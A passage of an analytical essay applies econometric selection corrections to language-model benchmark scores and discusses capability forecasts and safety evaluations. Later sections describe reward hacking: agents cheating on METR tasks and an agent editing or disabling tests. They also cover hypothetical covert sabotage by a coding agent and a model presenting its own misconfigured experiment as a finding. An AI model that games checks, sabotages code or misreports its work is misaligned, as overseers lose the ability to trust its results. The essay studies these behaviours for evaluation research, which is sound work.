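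Heckman treats the bias as the result of leaving $\lambda$ out of the regression. He notes that one warning sign is that a variable that affects only the choice can appear to affect the result. For example, having children may seem to lower women's wages only because it affects which women take jobs. Similarly, if answers that used a tool seem to improve when the tool becomes more expensive, this is probably because the model now uses it on different tasks.

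### A variable that affects only the choice

A single average isn't enough to apply the correction. The 5.40 in the table could come from a model with a true average of 5.00 and a $\rho\sigma$ of 0.5, or from one with a true average of 5.40 and no selection effect. To tell them apart, the analyst needs an instrument, a variable that affects how often the model picks the strategy but not how well the model performs when using it.

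Suppose a tester randomly varies the price of the hard strategy, and the same model picks it on half of the tasks when it is cheap and a fifth when it is expensive. The average marks are 5.40 and 5.70, which gives two equations:

$$5.40 = \mu + 0.80\,\rho\sigma, \qquad 5.70 = \mu + 1.40\,\rho\sigma .$$

Subtracting one from the other gives a $\rho\sigma$ of 0.5, and so a true average of 5.00.

Without an instrument, every variable the analyst has, such as task difficulty, affects both the choice and the result. Only the curvature of $\lambda$ can then separate the effect of selection from the direct effect of these variables. As the share of chosen tasks rises from 16% to 84%, $\lambda$ falls from 1.53 to 0.29. A straight line between those points would give 0.91 at 50%, but the true value is 0.80. The correction depends on this difference of 0.11, which comes from the assumption that the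 errors are normal. If the effect of difficulty on marks were itself slightly curved, the analyst could mistake that curve for selection. Taber notes that economists now often regard a Heckman correction without an instrument as highly problematic.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, used artificial data with known true values to measure how much an instrument matters. The unobserved influences on selection and outcome had a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome's error had a standard deviation of 0.5. For the kinds of cases that selection usually excluded, uncorrected predictions were off by an average of 0.44. With an instrument, the two-step correction reduced this to 0.002. Without the instrument, corrected predictions were off by 0.78 with the two-step method and by 0.58 with a method that fits both equations together.

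That joint method estimated the correlation as 0.14 instead of 0.9. Its 90% intervals still covered 85% of outcomes, but only because they had become very wide. A tester who checked only the coverage could easily have thought the correction was working.

Even with a good instrument, the estimate still relies partly on the normal curve. In the price example, the model never used the hard strategy on more than half of the tasks, so the estimate of 5.00 for all tasks is an extrapolation. Taber explains that avoiding this requires conditions where the chance of choosing the strategy approaches 100%, which a forced condition provides.

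Pass-or-fail marking adds another problem, because a result that can only be 0 or 1 doesn't have normal errors. Econometricians have a version of Heckman's method for such results, the bivariate probit. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) tested it and other versions in credit scoring, where lenders see repayments only from the applicants they accepted. Only one version did better than ignoring the selection, and only slightly, while both versions based on probits did worse. This shows that a correction designed for the right problem can do worse than no correction, but it is limited evidence about benchmarks, because predicting which applicants will repay is different from estimating a model's average success.

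### The effect among runs that a hint changed

A tester who accepts a narrower answer can also use an instrument without assuming normal distributions. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) shows that this answer is the average effect among the cases whose treatment the instrument changes.

Suppose a tester adds a hint about a search tool to a random half of a model's runs. The hint raises tool use from 40% to 70% of runs and success from 60% to 66%. If the hint never discourages the model from searching, there are three kinds of run. In 40% of runs the model would search anyway, in 30% it wouldn't search even with the hint, and in the remaining 30% the hint makes the difference. If the hint matters only by changing whether the model searches, the whole six-point gain comes from that last 30%. Searching must therefore have raised success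 in those runs by

$$\frac{66\% - 60\%}{70\% - 40\%} = 20 \text{ points}.$$

Imbens and Angrist call this a local average treatment effect, because it applies only to cases that the instrument changed. One of their examples is the US draft lottery for the Vietnam War. Men with low numbers were more likely to serve, so comparing earnings across lottery numbers shows how service affected the earnings of men who served only because of a low number.

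As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains, this estimate can't be extended to the other cases without further assumptions. The tool might help much more or much less in the 40% of runs that use it with or without the hint. A stronger hint would change a different set of runs and could give a different estimate. The 20 points are therefore not the difference in execution competence between searching and not searching, which covers every task. A developer who only has to decide whether to include the hint doesn't need the 20-point estimate, because the overall six-point gain is enough for that decision.

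The calculation is valid only if the hint never stops a model from using the tool in a run where it otherwise would have. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials screening applicants for a social programme. Even if one official accepts more people overall, the stricter one may accept some applicants whom the other rejects, because they weigh the criteria differently. Similarly, the hint "Search for recent events" might lead a model to search more on news questions but less on history questions.

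For example, suppose the hint makes the model start searching in 40% of runs, where searching raises success by 10 percentage points, and stop searching in another 10%, where searching would have raised it by 40. Tool use still rises by 30 points, but the gains and losses in success cancel out, so the estimated effect would be zero even though searching helps in every run that the hint changed.

Imbens and Angrist call this condition fundamentally untestable, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the instrument. Someone testing a language model can at least look for violations by running each task many times with and without the hint and checking whether the hint reduces tool use on any kind of task.

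### Hints, prices and outages

The instrument must affect success only through the choice, and this condition is harder to meet. Random assignment doesn't guarantee it, as Imbens and Angrist point out. A hint such as "searching may help here" is part of the prompt, and it may also make the model answer more carefully. If this alone raised success by two points in every run, only four of the six points would come from searching, and the true effect would be 13 points instead of 20. The estimate more than triples any such error because it divides by the 30-point rise in tool use.

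A stated price has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues found that telling models that tools were expensive made them call tools much less often, but it may also lead them to skip checks or make fewer calls on tasks where they still use the tool. Actual prices raise a different issue, because customers may send different tasks to a company that starts charging more for searches.

Outages look more promising. If the search tool is unavailable before a run starts, the prompt contains no instruction to work differently. An outage also prevents every run from using the tool, so the estimate covers all the runs that would have used it, not just those in which a nudge would have changed the model's choice. If the model uses the tool in 40% of runs when it is available, and the overall success rate is 60% then and 52% during outages, the tool raises the success rate by 8/0.4 = 20 percentage points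 in the runs that use it.

Unplanned outages are not always random, though. A service may fail mostly at busy times, when users are sending different tasks than usual. If the tool fails in the middle of a run, the model may also waste effort on calls that don't work. A tester can avoid both problems by removing the tool from randomly chosen runs before they begin.

Even withdrawing a tool at random may not isolate the effect of using it. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on tools and skills in agents, points out that a tool's description can affect the result even if the agent never uses the tool, for example by making the context longer. Removing the tool usually removes the description too. To check for this, a tester could look at tasks where the model never calls the tool when it is available. If success on those tasks changes when the tool is removed, something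 other than its use is affecting the results. Random withdrawal still seems the best of these instruments, because it involves no message about how the model should work.

### Bounds when there is no instrument

Without an instrument, a tester can still calculate a range for the forced success rate by assuming only that the missing results lie between the lowest and highest possible values. Manski (1990) used this approach to estimate ranges for causal effects in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*.

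Model B planned finely on 80% of tasks and succeeded on 60% of those, so it solved 48% of the benchmark with fine plans. Nobody knows how fine plans would have done on the other 20% of tasks. They might have failed on all of them or succeeded on all of them, so B's forced success rate with fine plans is between 48% and 68%. In general, if a model uses a strategy on a share $w$ of tasks and succeeds on a proportion $p$ of those, its forced success rate $r$ satisfies

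$$wp \;\le\; r \;\le\; wp + (1-w) .$$

The range is as wide as the share of tasks with missing results. For coarse plans, which B used on 20% of tasks, it runs from 18% to 98%. The advantage of fine plans over coarse ones could therefore be anything from −50 to +50 points. With two strategies and pass-or-fail results, the range for this difference is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so free-choice data alone can never show which strategy is better overall.

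*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned them as too conservative. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defends them as a starting point, because every assumption that narrows the range also makes the conclusion less credible. For that reason, they are worth calculating for a benchmark, where they take a minute and show how much of any more precise answer comes from assumptions.

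An instrument can narrow the range. The table continues the example of the search hint, with figures that fit the earlier ones.

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that use the tool | 40% | 70% |
| Successes with the tool, out of all runs | 30% | 49% |
| Successes without the tool, out of all runs | 30% | 17% |
| Possible success rate if every run used the tool | 30–90% | 49–79% |
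| Possible success rate if no run used the tool | 30–70% | 17–87% |

If the hint is random and affects only the choice, both columns describe the same underlying success rates, so the tester can use the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives the general formula. The success rate would be between 49% and 79% if every run used the tool and between 30% and 70% if none did, so the tool's average effect is between −21 and +49 percentage points. In the same data, the estimated effect is 20 points among the runs where the hint changed the choice. A tester should report this estimate along with the wider range for all runs, because it applies to less than a third of them.

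Assuming that the model chooses well also narrows the range, but the range may then exclude the true rate. Imbens describes this assumption in Roy's model, where a villager who fishes couldn't have earned more by hunting. For an AI model, it would mean that if the chosen strategy failed on a task, the other would have failed too, so neither forced success rate could be higher than the free-choice score. For Model B, this would limit both rates to 66%, but its true rate with fine plans is 67%.

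The assumption can be much further off for real models. In the search experiment by Wu, Lee and colleagues, Mistral scored 0.70 when it could choose whether to search and 0.83 when it had to search, which could not happen if the assumption held.

### Published uses on language-model scores

No published study appears to have used Heckman's correction, an instrumental variable or Manski's bounds to correct a language model's score for the model's own choice of strategy. Researchers have applied related methods to other kinds of selection.

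Howe's paper comes closest. Besides the artificial data, it uses tables from the website Papers with Code to examine which benchmark results researchers choose to publish. Howe fitted Heckman's model 13 times without an instrument. In eight of the fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of plus or minus 1, a standard sign that the data can't determine it. The other five estimates differed even in sign, with +0.87 for one pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe presents this as a warning and suggests that conference page limits or dataset release dates might serve as instruments.

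Other papers correct for the selection of models. The top model on a leaderboard is partly there by luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a correction by splitting each benchmark in half, ranking the models on one half and checking their scores on the other. In simulations where the true scores were known, the correction removed most of the bias. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) deals with developers who test several versions privately and submit only the best.

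*The GPT Surprise* (2024) estimates a local average treatment effect, in this case the effect of using GPT-4 on exam scores among students in a large coding class who took it up when offered access. The students, not an AI model, chose whether to use it.

Published uses are lacking, probably because most researchers who have the model can get a better answer by running it again.

### Running the model again

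Econometricians developed these corrections because, as Imbens and Angrist write, nobody ever observes the same person's result both with and without a treatment. Testers can come much closer to this with a language model, because they can give the same model the same task under every condition.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* lists several ways to pair the runs. They can be independent attempts at the same task, share a random seed, or branch from the same saved state. To branch, a tester could save the conversation and files just before an agent decides whether to search, then require one copy to search and prevent the other from searching. This comes very close to seeing both of a villager's earnings. Independent runs give only the average for each task, but that is enough to measure execution competence.

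Rerunning tasks with the choice forced is also more precise. With 1,000 runs in each group, the 20-point estimate from the search hint would have a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either side, compared with about four points if one group must search and the other can't. The hint is less precise because it changes the choice in only 30% of runs, so it would need about 11 times as many runs to match the forced comparison. The forced comparison also covers every task and doesn't need an instrument or assume normally distributed errors.

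Rerunning a model without controlling its choice doesn't have the same benefits. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) treats repeated runs of agents as a natural experiment. It examines 515 cases in which the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task over three runs, and compares the model's behaviour in the successful and failed runs. It argues that this isolates the causal effect of behaviour on success, but the comparison has the same weakness as Feng and colleagues' comparison of attempts at one question, because a problem early in a run may cause the model both to depart from the usual path and to fail.

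### Where corrections are still needed

The need for corrections is clearest with records from real use, because a tester often can't restore the files, websites and people that an agent dealt with. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) studied 101 recorded runs of an agent in a working system before the launch of Governor, software that intervenes when the agent's behaviour matches certain rules, and 246 runs after it. At least one rule fired in 193 of the later runs. The paper acknowledges that the tasks, the user's habits and other parts of the system may also have changed between the two periods. Comparing the 193 runs with the 53 in which no rule fired would be no better, because the rules respond to what the agent is doing.

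Switching Governor off for a random tenth of runs would have solved most of this. Companies that run agents could likewise switch off tools or planning instructions in a random share of runs, then use that random assignment as an instrument when analysing the records.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a related design for comparing two models in use. Both models prepare a response to the user's prompt, but the user sees and rates only one, picked at random. The analyst has a record of both responses. A company could use the design to compare two strategies of one model, at least for tasks where preparing a response doesn't affect the outside world.

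Outside testers have less control over closed systems. For example, some Claude models reject forced tool calls, but a tester can still withhold the tool in randomly chosen runs. This gives the tool's effect only in runs where the model would have chosen to use it. A hint to use the tool could extend the estimate to some of the other runs, if the tester is willing to assume that the hint affects results only by changing whether the model uses the tool.

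Corrections are least dependable for strategies that a tester can't impose without changing how the model carries them out. For example, telling Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool stopped them from making valid calls. Suggesting that a model plan in smaller steps may disrupt it less than ordering it to, but the suggestion can still change how the model works within each step, which would make it an invalid instrument. A tester could try several differently worded suggestions. Very different estimates would mean either that some suggestions affect more than the choice of strategy or that they change the choice on different tasks, and the estimates alone wouldn't show which.

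## Consequences for capability and safety forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress need scores from many generations of models, but testers can rerun a model with an assigned strategy only while the model is still available. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR of its earlier measurements, covers only 14 of the original 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer public. For older models, forecasters often have only scores from runs in which the models chose their own strategies. If those choices change from one generation to the next, the trend in scores can bend even if the models improve steadily.

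### Steady progress that looks like decline

In this invented example, each generation of models does five points better with both an easy strategy and a hard one, but also uses the hard one more often.

| Generation | Success with the easy strategy | Success with the hard strategy | Share of tasks done the hard way | Score | Score if the share had stayed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 20% | 54% | 54% |
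| 2 | 65% | 35% | 40% | 53% | 59% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 60% | 52% | 64% |
| 4 | 75% | 45% | 80% | 51% | 69% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 74% |
| 6 | 85% | 55% | 100% | 55% | 79% |
| 7 | 90% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 84% |

A forecaster with only the first five scores would see a loss of one point per generation and predict 49% and 48% for the next two. The actual scores are 55% and 60%, which would look like a sudden advance after a long decline.

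The hard strategy succeeds 30 points less often than the easy one, so each 20-point rise in its share lowers scores by six points, slightly more than the five points that each generation's improvement adds. Once the share reaches 100%, it can't rise further, and scores start to rise by five points per generation. If the share instead fell from 100% to 20% at the same rate, scores would rise by 11 points per generation and then slow to five, and people might conclude that progress had stalled.

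A habit that never changes does much less damage to a forecast. If every generation used the hard strategy on 60% of tasks, each score would be 18 points lower than with the easy strategy alone, but scores would still rise by five points each time. The total effect of a changing habit is also limited, because the share of tasks done with the hard strategy can't go above 100%. In the example, the change lowers scores by 24 points in total. That is a lot on a scale that ends at 100%, but it matters less on a scale with no upper limit.

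It is uncertain whether real models drift towards harder strategies. Larger Qwen3 models did not reason for noticeably longer than smaller ones, and in the web-search experiment, models that did better without search tended to search less.

### Time horizons

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate METR's time horizons, which have no upper end. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. It describes the difficulty of the task and not how long the agent works. METR gives each agent a large set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$:

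$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k} .$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In its January 2026 revision, METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval for the latter from about three hours to twelve. METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

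METR's standard tasks leave the model little choice of goal, because they come with precise instructions and an automatic check for success. METR also picks the scaffold after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, and it limits tokens and time. The model still decides how to divide the work, how much to test it and when to stop.

A model can also cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, and it may lose credit because METR reviews suspicious runs and changes their scores. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers in METR's May 2026 risk report judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. At that rate, a model's measured horizon on long tasks depends noticeably on how often it cheats.

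Repeated runs don't show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it made a poor choice. METR runs each task six times. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed may have been too hard for it, or it may have picked the same bad method every time, as Mistral did when it never searched the web.

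We can estimate how much a habit of picking bad methods would matter. According to Metavert, the same risk report put the best public models at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. This eightfold gap gives a $k$ of 2/3. Suppose the habit lowers success on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 40%, and lowers the odds of success by the same factor at every other length. The 50% horizon would fall to $12/1.5^{1.5}$, or about 6.5 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that drop is equivalent to only about three months of progress.

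If the habit developed over a single year, the horizon would double about 2.5 times that year instead of 3.3, and its doubling time would appear to be 4.9 months. The trend would then return to its old pace. So a change in strategy choice could plausibly mislead someone who studies one year of data, but it could not produce or hide a trend lasting many doublings unless choices kept getting better or worse.

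Other features of the measurement can change the trend by similar amounts. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon could grow quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and more slowly afterwards with no change in either competence or choice.

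The human times also depend on people's choices, because a task counts as longer when an expert works more carefully. METR mostly averages the times of human testers who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. As with a constant habit in the invented example, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. One bias that could change it, according to ErnestScribbler, is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger testers.

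### Comparing generations at matched budgets

A fixed token limit can also distort a trend if newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested for this, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They gave three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI the same scaffold and raised the token limit far above what testers usually allow.

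| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
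| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. But on those problems the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the limit rose. A low limit would have hidden part of the difference between generations.

Suppose an older model solves 30% of a benchmark with a million tokens and 32% with ten million, while a newer one solves 35% and 55%. The newer model leads by 5 points at the lower limit and 23 at the higher one. Comparing the older model at the lower limit with the newer one at the higher limit gives a difference of 25 points, of which the larger limit could account for 2 or 20, depending on which model is used to measure its effect. As with the choice of averages in Kitagawa's formula, no single figure is right. McFadyen and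 colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of success against tokens and comparing model generations over the same range of tokens.

Giving models the same budget doesn't equalise their choices, because a budget only sets a ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues removed one of these choices, when to stop. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try something quite different, up to 999 times, unless it kept submitting the same thing. On most benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. Compared with scoring only the first submission, this raised scores by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

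That scoring suits a test of what a persistent user could get from a model. It is less suited to predicting how the model will perform on its own, because someone has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. When the researchers gave no feedback and counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

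The study also has some evidence against the idea that stronger models choose longer routes. On tasks they could solve, newer models used fewer output tokens than older ones in four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, and about as many in the other two. Newer models solve harder tasks, which could distort the comparison, but the result for those four benchmarks was similar when McFadyen and colleagues used only tasks that every model could solve. Stronger models may still choose harder routes, because a model that takes fewer and larger steps, as Wu, Wang and colleagues predict for models with more skill within each step, would also use fewer tokens.

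### Open-ended work

METR's November update includes tasks with no automatic check, which leave more decisions to the model. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model could fail this task by choosing a question that isn't worth asking or by testing a good question badly, and a rating of the finished evaluation doesn't show which happened.

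Records from real work suggest much shorter horizons than forecasts do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. One extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is estimated from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR. When the comparison is matched by model, the ratio is smaller but still 33.

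Strategy choice is unlikely to explain most of the gap. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people grade the whole result than when automatic tests do. Employees also choose which tasks to give a model. If they keep the routine work for themselves or for simpler software and give the model the problems they are stuck on, the company's figures will understate what the model could do on typical tasks.

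Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

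One explanation is that a tie on an index can hide different abilities. Lee compares the earlier pair in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, giving GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 164, but putting Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164. If Epoch's tasks draw more on software skills than on mathematics, that would favour Anthropic's models. But the earlier pair already had these different strengths in October and still scored the same on Epoch's tasks. The ranking also depends on the type of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rate it poorly at software engineering.

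The other explanation is that the models choose easy strategies. Hong found that on research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. A model that stops after one draft has chosen an easy strategy over a more demanding one, which is the opposite of taking on too much. But the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model can't see that its first draft is poor, it has no reason to write a second, and the problem is its judgement of quality rather than its choice of strategy.

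McFadyen and colleagues show how much that kind of judgement can matter. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the scaffold gave models feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when it didn't. The models could often find a better answer once they knew the first was wrong.

Epoch could separate the two explanations by requiring three drafts of every task. If the last draft were much better than the first, the models would have been stopping too early. If the drafts varied in quality but the models kept picking bad ones, poor judgement would be the more likely cause. The graders should choose the best draft with one set of ratings and score it with another, so that lucky ratings don't inflate the result. Running this test on both models would show whether the 17-point gap shrinks when neither can stop after one draft.

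Hong and colleagues' October test includes an apparent case of too much ambition. Epoch asked for a graphic in its own style, and Fable 5.1 produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so it could probably have made a simpler one here. But this is only one chart, and copying a house style from examples is a different skill from making a basic chart.

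The October test also shows how easily token limits can mislead. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

### Ability that a model doesn't use

A model that stops at its first draft may have ability it isn't using. Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They defined goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards its given goal. They tested each model on the parts of a task separately, used those results to predict how well it should do on the whole task, and treated any shortfall as unused ability.

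Suppose a model has to measure some blocks, work out which of them make the tallest tower, and build it. When each step is a separate task, it succeeds 95%, 90% and 95% of the time, respectively. If failures are independent, it should complete the whole job 81% of the time. If it completes the job only 60% of the time, its success rate is about three-quarters of the predicted rate. It might, for example, measure each block once during the full job, but several times when measuring is the whole task.

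Everitt and colleagues found that most models fell short of their predicted results. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, differed from task performance, and changed only moderately with motivational prompts.

A model may fall short without choosing to, because a long job gives it more to keep track of and it may do each part worse. If its success rates for the three parts drop to 90%, 80% and 85%, it will complete 61% of the jobs while trying just as hard. Wu, Wang and colleagues' formula includes this kind of error as the chance of losing one's place. Motivating prompts had a modest effect, which also fits this explanation, but a promise of partial credit had a large effect on the coding model that kept abandoning its repairs.

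For forecasts, the cause of the gap matters less than whether developers can remove it. If better training closed the gap, the model's score on the full task would jump from 60% to 81% without any improvement in the separate skills. Testing those skills as well as the full task would give forecasters some warning of the jump.

### Dangerous capabilities and unprompted behaviour

Developers and governments use test scores to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but a model's poor choice of strategy can hide how dangerous it is. Suppose a model is tested on breaking into a practice computer network. It succeeds 40% of the time when it uses known weaknesses and 10% of the time when it looks for new ones. When it is free to choose, it looks for new ones in 90% of runs, so it scores 13%. A safety rule that applied at 25% would not cover this model, even though an attacker could raise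 its success rate to 40% by telling it to use only known weaknesses.

The difference is more serious when an attacker can make repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can see which ones work, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 50% at the free-choice rate and 92% at the forced rate. The relevant figure for misuse is therefore the model's success rate with the best strategy an attacker could find and impose.

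McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report results at both high and low token budgets for similar reasons. High-budget results show what well-funded attackers could do, and low-budget results show what people with fewer resources could do. In their data on 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate what a better-funded attacker could achieve.

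A forced score can mislead in the other direction when the concern is what a model does unprompted. Suppose a tester instructs a coding agent to hide a harmful change in a program, and it succeeds 40% of the time. This shows that the agent is able to do it, but says nothing about how often it would try. If it tries in one run out of a thousand without any such instruction and also succeeds in 40% of those, the rate of successful sabotage is one in 2,500 runs. In general, the expected number of such events in $N$ runs is

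$$N\,w\,p ,$$

where $w$ is how often the model picks the harmful strategy when left free and $p$ is how often it succeeds in those runs. With ten million runs, this agent would succeed about 4,000 times, so a low rate doesn't make the problem small.

Testers can't safely substitute the forced success rate for $p$. If the agent tries only when the change would be easy to hide, it might succeed in 80% of the cases it picks, and an estimate based on the forced rate would be half the true number. Rare choices are also hard to measure. A tester who sees no sabotage in 1,000 runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%, which is three times the rate in this example. Forcing attempts helps show how bad an attempt could be, but estimating how often attempts happen takes a very large number of free runs under realistic conditions.

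### Will failures look like accidents?

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, predicts that failures of advanced AI will tend to resemble industrial accidents, in which a system does something unpredictable, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were less consistent when the models reasoned or acted for longer, and that larger models did not reliably avoid this problem. They expect inconsistency to remain a large part of how more capable models fail, because people will give those models harder tasks that take more steps. They add that a language model is not naturally an optimiser of any goal and has to be trained to act like one. They don't conclude that AI will be safe, because accidents can do great harm, but they think their forecast makes it more important to study errors that training introduces, such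 as rewarding the wrong thing.

The forecast depends on how long future models will reason, which both developers and models will influence. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often use fewer tokens on a fixed task. Total tokens per run will therefore grow only if the tasks people assign get longer faster than models reduce the tokens they need per hour of human work. If assigned tasks doubled in length every 3.6 months while the tokens needed per hour of human work halved, runs would stay the same length. Longer runs seem more likely because the horizon is growing so quickly, but this is an assumption about future choices that the experiments did not test.

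Whether the forecast holds also depends on why future runs are long. Errors were less consistent in longer runs when length varied naturally, but larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced inconsistency in most of the models. The forecast has decent support if runs are long because a model is stuck. If they are long because developers have trained models to check their work, errors might become both rarer and more consistent.

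Even if the forecast is right about proportions, the number of consistent failures could rise. Suppose a model's error is 0.40 and half of it is consistent, while a later model's error is 0.20 and only 30% of it is consistent. The consistent part falls from 0.20 to 0.06, but if people use the later model for ten times as many tasks, the total consistent error triples.

A more basic objection is that inconsistent results don't imply the absence of a goal. An agent that wants its code to pass a set of tests by any means might edit the tests in one run, write code that recognises them in another, and disable the program that runs them in a third. Each method can leave a different set of tests passing or failing, so a measure based on those results could record a lot of variance even though the agent had the same aim every time and only its method changed. Consistent results don't imply a goal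 either, since a model that has learned a false date will give the same wrong answer every time without pursuing anything.

Successful cheating is even harder to detect with this measure. If an agent cheats and the automatic check passes it, the result counts as correct and adds nothing to either part of the error. METR's reviewers found such cases in at least 16% of apparent successes on long tasks, the kind of task on which the forecast predicts accidents. The data behind the forecast could therefore miss the failures most relevant to it, though this doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, who expect problems with badly specified rewards to matter more. A better test would have reviewers read transcripts of long runs, including successful ones, and record what the agent appeared to be trying to achieve in each.
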